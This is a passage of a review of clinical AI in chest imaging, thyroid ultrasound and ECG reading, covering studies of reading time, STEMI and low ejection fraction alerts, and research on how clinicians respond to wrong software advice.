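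A Singapore study found a much larger time saving. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays between them without AI. At least four weeks later, each radiologist reported the same X-rays again with AI. In this second session, Lunit's software put the urgent cases first and listed its findings with a heatmap and a probability for each. The radiologist accepted or rejected each finding, and the software put the accepted ones into a structured report.

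With AI, median reading time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal. Some of this drop probably has little to do with AI. Every radiologist read the X-rays without AI first, so they had already seen them when they did the AI session. The hospital's image archive timed the session without AI, apparently in whole minutes, while the AI platform timed the other. The researchers also required everyone to use the reporting tool, which hospitals don't normally do.

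The study's other main result is a 91% fall in average "turnaround time", from 876 minutes to 82. This was measured from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. Faster reading can't fully explain the fall. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays evenly, each had about 132, which would take less than nine hours even at four minutes each. But in the unaided session, the median X-ray waited more than 11 hours before anyone opened it, so the unaided figure must include time when the radiologists were doing something else.

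Sridharan and colleagues measured how often the radiologist's report matched the software's findings, but did not assess accuracy. The two matched completely in 51% of cases. Radiologists removed at least one finding in 47% and added one in 3%, and the researchers take the removals as a sign that radiologists were still thinking for themselves. That is a reasonable reading for the false findings they deleted, but the removals are much weaker evidence that radiologists would catch abnormalities the software missed, which are the main worry when a radiologist signs off a normal X-ray in 12 seconds. Because the same radiologist had reported each X-ray with and without AI, comparing the two reports could have shown whether any findings were missed.

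### Faster reading without better accuracy

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises an experiment in which Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured both reading time and accuracy. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the chest X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial programs. The sessions were at least 14 days apart, and the researchers shuffled the order of the cases. The reference standard was the final hospital report, with CT findings where they existed.

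Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the programs consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lung, several pairings of radiologist and program did worse than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. This is disappointing because inexperienced readers are supposed to gain most from such software. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is also a problem if it makes junior radiologists less likely to consult senior ones, and requests for senior advice did fall in some pairings.

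AI software doesn't always shorten reading time. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (2022) reports that the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after health-screening centres introduced Lunit's software. Readers who need only 14 seconds have little time to save, and the software gave them a second opinion to look at. There is more time to save on chest CT. In *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, Hall (2026) describes a retrospective study in which software for assessing lung nodules cut the median reporting time by more than three minutes.

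None of these studies measured total workload, as the MASAI trial did for screen readings. Northwestern's estimate of 12 shifts covers only documentation time. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, argues in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage programs can slow a department down because somebody has to check whether every flag is real. In LungIMPACT, there were thousands of false nodule flags on X-rays from five trusts. Checking them would add little work if each took a few seconds, but if even a small fraction led to a CT scan, they could easily use up the time that faster reading saves.

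### Emergency departments

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A small one can be hard to see on an X-ray, and if it grows, it can quickly become fatal. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested whether software helps the emergency doctors who often read these X-rays first. In an online survey, 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 X-rays, ten of which showed a pneumothorax. For each X-ray, they said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then looked at the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

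Five of the X-rays showed a subtle pneumothorax. In 339 responses to these X-rays, doctors first answered that there was no pneumothorax. After seeing the software's marks, they changed their decision and asked for a CT scan in 211 of the 339 (62%). In the other 128, they rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance. The software was right on all 20 X-rays by design, so the survey couldn't measure how many doctors would have followed a false mark.

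In the survey, the share of responses in favour of a CT scan also rose from 8% to 27% after doctors saw the marks, but these figures exaggerate the change. The first question offered CT only as part of the answer "not sure", so a doctor who confidently saw a pneumothorax was counted as not wanting a scan. The second question asked everyone about CT directly. Cırıl and colleagues acknowledge that the two questions are not equivalent. The survey recorded what doctors said they would do, and did not include any of the four measures of time, workload and outcome.

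Northwestern's hospitals tested pneumothorax alerts on real patients in a silent trial. From February to April 2024, software searched the AI-drafted reports on 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt attention. It raised 78 flags, about one a day, and 56 were correct according to the radiologist's report. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria and led a radiologist to contact the treating team.

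The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists contacted the team after a median of 24.5 minutes. An alert could therefore shorten the typical reporting delay by at most about 24 minutes, and by less if someone had to check it first. The longer delays are a stronger reason to use alerts. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called them back six hours later. Another patient's treating team learned of the pneumothorax 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level suddenly dropped. Because clinicians never saw the alerts, nobody knows whether they would have acted on them.

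Sridharan and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues in emergency patients with acute breathing problems. In that trial, AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays made no significant difference to workflow efficiency.

For CT scans, the value of an alert depends on whether anyone is already waiting for the result. Sometimes a scan done for another reason shows a clot in the lungs that nobody suspected, and the scan may wait in the routine queue. Topff and colleagues (2023) found that software that moved such scans forward shortened the time to diagnosis. When a stroke is suspected, the treating team is usually waiting for the scan, so an alert saves less time. It could still matter, because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked, but a hospital would need to measure the time to treatment to find out.

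### Thyroid ultrasound

An ultrasound operator chooses which image the software receives, so the quality of its advice depends partly on the operator. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a Copenhagen hospital. Twenty operators scanned five volunteer patients with lumps in the thyroid gland. Eight operators were medical students, three were new to neck ultrasound and nine used it regularly. Each operator graded the lump, ran Samsung's S-Detect program on their best image and then graded the lump again. The researchers used the grades and the size of the lump to work out whether the operator was in effect recommending a biopsy, and compared this with the joint opinion of three experts.

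Operators made the right recommendation 69.8% of the time before the advice and 69.3% after it. They changed their recommendation in 11 cases, four for the better and seven for the worse. Seven of the 11 changes came from students, whose accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, although with so few operators the drop could be due to chance. The experiment measured decisions, not time or patient outcomes.

S-Detect may have failed to help partly because it only classifies a lump as "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", while the operator has to decide whether the risk justifies a biopsy. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, but only one of the four had cancer. For the other three, a correct "possibly benign" result could still lead the operator to decide against a biopsy that the experts wanted. S-Detect also did badly on the one cancer, which it classified as malignant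 in only 15% of the scans.

S-Detect's accuracy on the same patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Each operator scanned only five patients, so this range is two to five correct answers, and luck accounts for some of it. Experience made little difference, since the program was right in 74% of the students' scans and 72% of the regular users'. Most earlier studies of the program avoided this source of error because highly experienced operators did the scanning and chose the best image for the program. Li and Wang also distinguish reader experiments from live scanning.

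## Results from ECG reading

Emergency departments record an ECG from nearly everyone who arrives with chest pain. Staff then have minutes to decide whether to call the team that reopens blocked arteries. Delay lets heart muscle die, but calling the team for the wrong patient brings in several specialists and leads to an invasive procedure the patient doesn't need. Most of the trials of ECG software concern this decision. Others use the ECG to look for disease that doctors cannot see on the trace.

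### Finding a blocked artery in time

When a clot completely blocks a coronary artery, the heart muscle beyond it starts to die. Cardiologists reopen the artery by passing a thin tube into it and inflating a small balloon. *Door-to-balloon time* is the time from the patient's arrival at hospital until the artery is reopened. The risk of death is about three times higher when this time exceeds 90 minutes, according to UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection*. Some of that difference may arise because the sickest patients take longer to diagnose and stabilise.

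The usual sign of a blocked artery is in the ST segment, the short, normally level stretch of the ECG between the main spike of each heartbeat and the wave after it. In a STEMI, this stretch rises. Guidelines specify how far it must rise, and in how many neighbouring leads, before a patient qualifies for emergency treatment.

Some patients with a blocked artery show no ST elevation, or too little to meet the diagnostic threshold. Doctors then need further tests to find the cause of the pain, which delays treatment (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Other patients have ST elevation but no blocked artery, for example because of thickened heart muscle, inflammation around the heart or a harmless variation. Calling the catheter team for one of these patients is known as a false activation.

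According to Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, 50% of blocked arteries don't meet the STEMI criteria, and 25% to 40% of activations are false. The company sells software for this problem, so it has a reason to choose high figures, but the hospital studies described below found false activation rates of 39% and 42%. Doctors also misread clear cases. Chin-Sheng Lin, a cardiologist in Taipei, told a press conference that emergency physicians initially misdiagnose 20.5% of STEMIs (Healio (2023)).

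### Minutes saved in Taipei and Busan

Lin's hospital ran ARISE, the first randomised trial to show that software can speed up the response to a STEMI. A neural network read each ECG and messaged the front-line doctor and the cardiologist on duty if it found a STEMI. The researchers randomised dates rather than patients, and staff knew whether the alerts were on. The trial included 43,234 patients, and the ARISE team reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that the alerts cut the median door-to-balloon time from 96 minutes to 82.

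Very few of those patients had STEMI. MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner* (2023), which covers an earlier presentation of the results, reports 77 confirmed cases on days with alerts and 68 on days without. The time from ECG to catheter laboratory activation fell from 52.3 to 43.3 minutes. An alert should shorten this step because the cardiologist hears about the patient without waiting for a colleague to notice the trace and phone.

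The software found about 89% of the STEMIs, and 88% of its alerts were correct, which is very high for a condition that only about one patient in 300 had. Among 100,000 similar patients, it would find roughly 295 of 330 STEMIs and raise only about 40 false alarms. Brahmajee Nallamothu, a Michigan cardiologist who took no part in the trial, was impressed but told MDedge that missing one STEMI in ten "can still be considered a big deal". He wanted to know, for instance, whether the missed patients were more often women.

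ARISE took place at one hospital with short follow-up, and Lin acknowledged that only a larger study could show whether the time saved reduces deaths.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, tried a similar approach in Busan, South Korea, but without randomisation. Throughout 2024, the emergency department alternated between days when doctors saw the software's reading immediately and days when they read the ECG without it. The program, ECG Buddy, can read a photograph of a printed ECG. The study included 1,524 adults.

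The average door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on software days and 47.3 on other days. The difference was largest for patients with unusual symptoms, such as stomach pain or dizziness, who waited 42 minutes with the software and 57 without it. This is plausible, since a prompt helps most when the doctor isn't expecting a heart attack. Hospital death rates did not clearly differ (17.0% with the software and 16.8% without).

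Choi and colleagues compared the software's accuracy with that of doctors who had read the same ECGs alone. Experts judged that 60 of these ECGs showed a STEMI and 58 did not. The software found 58 of the 60 STEMIs (96.7%) and the doctors found 41 (68.3%). The software raised 14 false alarms and the doctors raised nine, so its specificity was 75.9% and theirs was 84.5%. The researchers report the difference in specificity as significant, although a difference of five ECGs could easily be due to chance.

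Other figures in the paper are less favourable to the software. After the researchers adjusted for the time of day, the month and differences between the patients, the door-to-balloon time on software days was 0.95 times that on other days, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.03, so the true saving could be zero. An appendix covering 1,250 suspected cases gives a sensitivity of about 94% with the software and 91% without it. That gap is three percentage points instead of 28, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy. The groups also differed, as women made up 48% of patients on software days and 63% on other days.

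Choi and colleagues had no external funding and declared no conflicts of interest, so commercial bias is not a concern with their study. But ARISE is much better evidence that alerts save time. There was also more time to save in Taipei, because doctors in Busan were already reopening arteries well within 90 minutes.

### False activations of the catheter team

Queen of Hearts, made by Powerful Medical, is a neural network that reads photographs of ECGs through an app called PMcardio. The company says it trained the network on the results of coronary angiography and blood tests as well as doctors' opinions of the trace. These labels should be more reliable than opinions alone.

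In the main US evaluation, which was retrospective, researchers led by UC Davis Health reviewed the records of patients at three hospitals for whom doctors had activated the emergency treatment protocol between January 2020 and May 2024. The company, under its brand name PMcardio (2025), reported that the study included 1,032 patients. Tests confirmed a STEMI in 58% of them, and the other 42% were false activations. Queen of Hearts identified 553 of the roughly 600 STEMIs from the first ECG, compared with 427 for standard triage, and would have reduced false activations from 42% to about 8%. In its account of the study, UC Davis Health doesn't say who funded it.

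The choice of patients favours the software because everyone in the study had already triggered the catheter team. The study therefore left out patients with misleading ECGs whom doctors had correctly sent elsewhere. It also can't show how many false alarms Queen of Hearts would raise among the much larger group of patients not suspected of having a STEMI.

Letting such software cancel activations would be risky. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025) reviewed 304 activations at one academic hospital, of which 118 (39%) were false. The model, which the abstract does not name, correctly classified 86 of those 118 as false. But its sensitivity was 89%, so cancelling on its results would also have turned away about 20 of the 186 patients who did have a blocked artery. Cancelling would have avoided about four unnecessary procedures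 for every patient wrongly turned away. In the three-hospital study, the ratio was nearer eight to one. Neither ratio would justify cancelling the team on the software's result alone, though a doubtful result could be a good reason to repeat the ECG or ask a cardiologist.

Queen of Hearts did much worse in Portugal. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past ECGs from 812 patients admitted to a Porto hospital with a heart attack. The abstract lists no funder.

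| Reading of the Porto ECGs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queen of Hearts | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Experienced cardiologists | 59.8% | 90.2% |
| Standard STEMI criteria | 54.2% | 81.2% |

Part of the explanation is probably that the Porto cases were harder. Every patient in the US study had raised someone's concern, whereas Porto included all kinds of heart attack, and its cardiologists also missed two in five blocked arteries. But harder cases may not explain everything, because the software's advantage over standard methods was also smaller in Porto. Its detection rate for STEMIs in the US was 21 percentage points higher than that of standard triage, while its detection rate for blocked arteries in Porto was only five points higher than that of the standard criteria. Alves and colleagues recommend calibrating the software locally and testing it prospectively at several hospitals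 before wide use.

Powerful Medical advertises that door-to-balloon time falls by an average of 48 minutes after hospitals introduce its software, more than three times the reduction in ARISE. This reduction may have other causes, such as new staff or a reorganised emergency pathway. Jozef Bartunek, one of the cardiologists the company quotes on the drop in false activations, is also its co-founder.

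In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route for devices with no equivalent on the market. The authorisation covers detecting acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. The other modules in PMcardio remain investigational in the US. Queen of Hearts also has European certification. The company says the clinician remains responsible for the final decision.

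### Blocked arteries without ST elevation

Software could help most with the patients the standard criteria miss. The European Society of Cardiology's *Can AI improve the detection of occlusion MIs from ECGs* describes a model that flagged 47% of the patients whose door-to-balloon time exceeded two hours. Of the flagged patients, 88% had a heart attack without ST elevation. Their median level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was about three times that of the unflagged patients, so the model tended to flag those with more damage.

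Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, tested this use prospectively in Bolzano, Italy. They enrolled 1,490 patients who had symptoms of a heart attack but no ST elevation. A certified smartphone program, which the abstract doesn't name, read the first ECG while doctors followed the normal pathway of repeated troponin tests and, for 283 patients, coronary angiography. Angiography found 118 blocked arteries. The program flagged 108 patients, 91 of whom had a blocked artery.

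The European Society of Cardiology announced that the AI had correctly identified 84% of cases and human ECG reading 42%. These figures are easy to misread, because the 84% is the program's positive predictive value (91 of 108 flags) and the 42% is the share of angiography patients who had a blocked artery (118 of 283). The program's sensitivity was 77%, and it missed 27 patients whom the normal pathway found. Its advantage is that it gives an answer from the first ECG, while doctors are still waiting for the blood tests. This could bring some patients' treatment forward, but skipping the troponin tests because the program found nothing would be dangerous.

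A much larger trial in Turkey, DIFOCCULT-3, enrolled 6,007 patients. Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, explain that the researchers assigned cardiologists to one of two approaches, and each patient received the approach of the team on duty. One group relied on ST elevation and the guidelines' extra criteria for high-risk patients. The other actively looked for a blocked artery, using their own judgement, AI reading of the ECG and bedside ultrasound.

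Among patients without clear ST elevation, the active search detected 63.7% of the blocked arteries and the guidelines' criteria detected 7.1%. The active search also wrongly classified 20% of patients without a blocked artery as urgent, compared with 4% for the guidelines' criteria. DIFOCCULT-3 can't establish that AI reading speeds up treatment, because the cardiologists who had the AI also had the ultrasound and instructions to search harder. Powerful Medical nevertheless presents it as a demonstration of this. The trial's main purpose is to find out whether fewer patients die within a year.

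TITAN OMI, a trial that has been recruiting since August 2025, should isolate the software's effect better. The researchers plan to randomise 500 patients with suspected heart attacks who don't meet the STEMI criteria. According to Syfrah's summary of the registration, they will measure whether AI-assisted reading leads to earlier treatment and less heart damage.

### Looking for hidden disease

In opportunistic screening, software searches a routine ECG for disease unrelated to the reason it was recorded. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* compares this to a radiologist noticing an unexpected lump on the adrenal gland while scanning a patient's kidneys. Because the ECG has already been recorded, the extra reading costs little unless it leads to further tests.

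The best-studied use of automated ECG reading is detecting a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and a value of 50% or less suggests a weak heart. Patients may have no symptoms at first, and drugs can slow the heart's decline.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the EAGLE trial tested alerts for a low ejection fraction in 22,641 patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices. Between August 2019 and March 2020, a neural network read the routine ECGs of patients with no known heart failure. The researchers randomly assigned half of the care teams to receive the results. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* notes that clinicians on these teams could still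 decide whether to investigate.

A positive result triggered an email that suggested a heart ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes follow-up emails to clinicians who neither ordered the ultrasound nor gave a reason for declining it. According to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, these emails came weekly.

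Yao and colleagues, who ran EAGLE, published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2021.

| EAGLE result within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnosis, patients with a positive AI result | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Heart ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Heart ultrasound, patients with a positive AI result | 49.6% | 38.1% |

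The alerts led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, with little change in the total number of ultrasounds. If every diagnosis came from an ultrasound, just under 40% of the scanned patients with a positive result had a low ejection fraction, with or without alerts. The alerts helped by getting more patients with a positive result scanned. Despite the reminders, half of the patients with a positive result had no ultrasound, and nobody knows how many of them had a low ejection fraction.

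*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar randomised trial among hospital inpatients in Taiwan. The alerts again increased diagnoses, but the mechanism differed. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review from August 2026, doctors on non-cardiology wards responded by consulting cardiologists more often. Doctors did not order more ultrasounds overall, but the ones they ordered found more disease. The review adds that neither trial was designed to show whether earlier diagnosis benefited patients.

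Another trial in Taiwan, reported by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, did measure deaths. It included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Software used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying and warned physicians in the alert group about high-risk patients. The message did not name a disease. The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* quotes the message's request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". Physicians could follow a link to the ECG and the prediction.

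Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. This is a 17% reduction, or one death fewer for about every 140 patients. None of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one had deaths as its main outcome (Topol, *When medical AI is lifesaving*). The benefit was mostly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was 31% lower with alerts. Among these high-risk patients, those in the alert group also received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of those without alerts (HCPLive, 2024).

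Such a large effect from a one-line warning needs confirmation. The uncertainty range for the overall reduction is 1% to 30%, so it only just excludes no effect. The tenfold difference in cardiac deaths must be based on very few deaths, because its range is extremely wide (44% to 99%). The comparison group received no warnings, so the trial can't show whether the ECG software chose patients better than a simple score based on pulse, blood pressure and breathing would have. Chin-Sheng Lin helped run this trial, ARISE and the inpatient trial, so a repeat by another group in another country would be especially valuable.

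### Confirming what the trace does not show

A doctor can check a STEMI alert by looking for ST elevation, comparing neighbouring leads and repeating the ECG a few minutes later, but can't check an alert for a low ejection fraction this way. The network may combine differences across many leads that are too small to see, and cardiologists have no agreed rule for reading an ejection fraction from a trace. A normal-looking ECG is not evidence against the alert, because the software is meant to find disease in ECGs that look normal.

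The doctor therefore has to judge whether the patient's symptoms and history justify another test.

| The software's advice | Can a doctor check it on the trace? | Test that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| STEMI | Usually | Coronary angiography |
| Blocked artery without ST elevation | Sometimes, with training | Coronary angiography |
| Low ejection fraction | No | Heart ultrasound |
| High pressure in the lung's arteries | Not reliably | A catheter in the right side of the heart |
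| High risk of death | No | None |

A heart ultrasound is painless and safe, so a false alarm about the ejection fraction leads mainly to expense, lost time and some worry. Pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the lung's arteries, is harder to confirm because that requires a catheter, which is invasive. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared Tempus ECG-PH, software that looks for signs of this condition, on August 21, 2026. Hodson's *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (2026) explains that the software gives a yes-or-no result for patients aged 40 or over with symptoms such as breathlessness, and that doctors should not use it alone to make the diagnosis. An ultrasound can help them decide who needs the catheter.

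No test can confirm a warning that a patient is at high risk of death. If the patient survives after extra care, the warning may have been wrong, or the care may have worked. Researchers can tell whether such warnings help only by comparing groups of patients, as Lin and colleagues did.

American hospitals have a financial reason to use software that looks for hidden disease. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 for each assessment with such software, much as it once paid extra for computer-aided mammogram reading.

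## How wrong advice changes the reading of images

When software misreads an image, the patient depends on the clinician to notice. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this by giving them deliberately wrong advice and by recording how they respond to a working program's real mistakes. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse with deliberately wrong advice than with correct advice. It is less clear how much of the drop is due to automation bias, or how often such a drop would happen with the software hospitals use.

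### Errors first studied in cockpits

Automation bias can cause commission errors, such as ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow, and omission errors, such as overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it. Under-reliance on correct advice is the opposite fault.

These ideas come from aviation. In the 1990s, computers were taking over cockpit tasks such as navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the mistakes pilots made with them in simulated flights. They described automation bias as a shortcut: the pilot uses the computer's cue instead of looking for information. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they had expected but that had not been there.

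People also miss things without a computer's help, so in *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether the aid itself caused errors. Eighty students tracked a moving target on a screen while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced when the map or a gauge needed a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 such events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, and students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate.

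Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 without it. An aid that is right often enough can be worth having even if it causes some errors that people would not otherwise make.

### How far accuracy falls

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. Beside each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI program but had actually been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

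| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, a typical inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one rated five or six. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). With correct advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so experience mattered mainly when the software was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that made a finding look more serious than it was, which would lead to unnecessary tests in a real screening programme.

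These figures show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the program was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of software in clinical use, and that the readings did not affect any patients. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. For example, radiologists may have become more careful after noticing several mistakes, in which case each mistake would be more likely to mislead them if mistakes were rare.

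Dratsch and colleagues also had no readings without advice for comparison, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, some of which may have been harder than others. A rating counted as wrong if it missed the exact category, even if the mistake wouldn't have changed the patient's care.

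*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment on omission errors, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without software prompts. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The test was small and contained many more software errors than a reader would normally meet, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even a much smaller drop would be a concern, because these are the cancers for which the patient relies entirely on the human reader.

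### Whether readers trust software too much

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether radiologists have too much faith in machines by changing only the stated source of the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

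Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were misled by it just as much. A survey in which radiologists express doubts about software is therefore weak evidence that they will resist its mistakes.

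Much of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to go along with advice, whether it comes from software or a person. But a radiologist usually looks at the image before asking a colleague for an opinion, whereas software can show its answer first. Software also can't discuss the case, so the radiologist has less chance to find out that the advice rests on a weak argument.

Gaube and colleagues also report large differences between individuals, but their experiment is little evidence that some radiologists are much more gullible than others. About 28% of radiologists were right on both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28%, whom the researchers describe as susceptible, were wrong on both. With only two such cases per person, luck alone would put a quarter of the radiologists in each group if all of them had an even chance of resisting wrong advice. The differences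 between cases are more informative. Wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers are known to overlook disease.

An MIT experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), found that radiologists gave too little weight to a real AI program's predictions. The researchers hired 180 radiologists through companies that read images remotely for hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without the program's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The program's predictions were more accurate than those of almost two-thirds of the radiologists.

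Seeing those predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved clearly towards the predictions. They did better when the program's predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, but worse when it was in between. The predictions also helped on cases where radiologists were uncertain and hurt on cases where they were already sure. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy.

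Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. The results fitted a model in which radiologists give the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treat the two as independent evidence when they are not.

The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, sees a shadow and raises the chance to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The software also gives 75%. If the two had separate evidence, multiplying the odds would give 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the software is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds almost nothing and the chance is still about 75%.

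In the researchers' model, a radiologist whose only error was underweighting the software would still benefit from it, though less than they could. But double counting can do harm. These estimates depend on the model and on the reference standard, which was the combined opinion of five chest radiologists because most of these diseases have no definitive test. The researchers checked their results against other versions of that standard.

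These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Dratsch and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. A radiologist may give advice too little weight overall and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. Anyone who sensibly uses a fairly accurate adviser will sometimes be misled, because they can't always tell which advice is wrong. To prove bias, researchers therefore have to show more than a drop in accuracy with wrong advice. They also have to work out how much weight the advice deserved, as the MIT team tried to do. Under-reliance is common in practice too, as when NHS arbitrators overruled correct flags from Google's mammography system.

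### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several reasons why readers accept wrong advice. Accepting an answer is quicker than checking it, and readers may trust software that has been right before. They may also anchor on the first answer they see, or be under time pressure. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Skitka tested whether people fail to check the other evidence or look at it and discount it. In three further studies, participants read about situations where a computer and the gauges disagreed in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear power plant. They did not have to look for the gauge readings, and they knew how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that students in the earlier experiment went wrong because they had not looked at the gauges rather than because they disbelieved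 them.

That explanation fits omission errors in radiology fairly well, since a reader who sees no marks may stop searching too soon. It fits commission errors less well, because a radiologist who looks carefully at a marked shadow still has to decide what it is, whereas a pilot can read a gauge at a glance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, finds that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Radiologists in busy departments often have such competing tasks, but most experiments on radiologists have not included them.

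Saved effort is often described as laziness or complacency. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that this is too simple. They had studied the older mammography software that marks suspicious areas, and they list several other ways in which it could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader learns from experience that unmarked mammograms are usually normal, and so searches them less thoroughly.
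- The marks lead to more recalls, and the reader compensates by demanding stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose mammogram is unmarked.
- The reader spends so much time and attention dismissing false marks that the search for other signs suffers.
- A correct mark appears among several obviously false ones, and the reader dismisses them all.

The first two mechanisms can be reasonable responses to software that is usually right. The last two don't require the reader to trust the software. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers could make more errors with the software even while saying they distrusted it. Their list is partly conjecture, and they have not measured how often each mechanism operates. But it explains why telling radiologists to be less trusting might not work.

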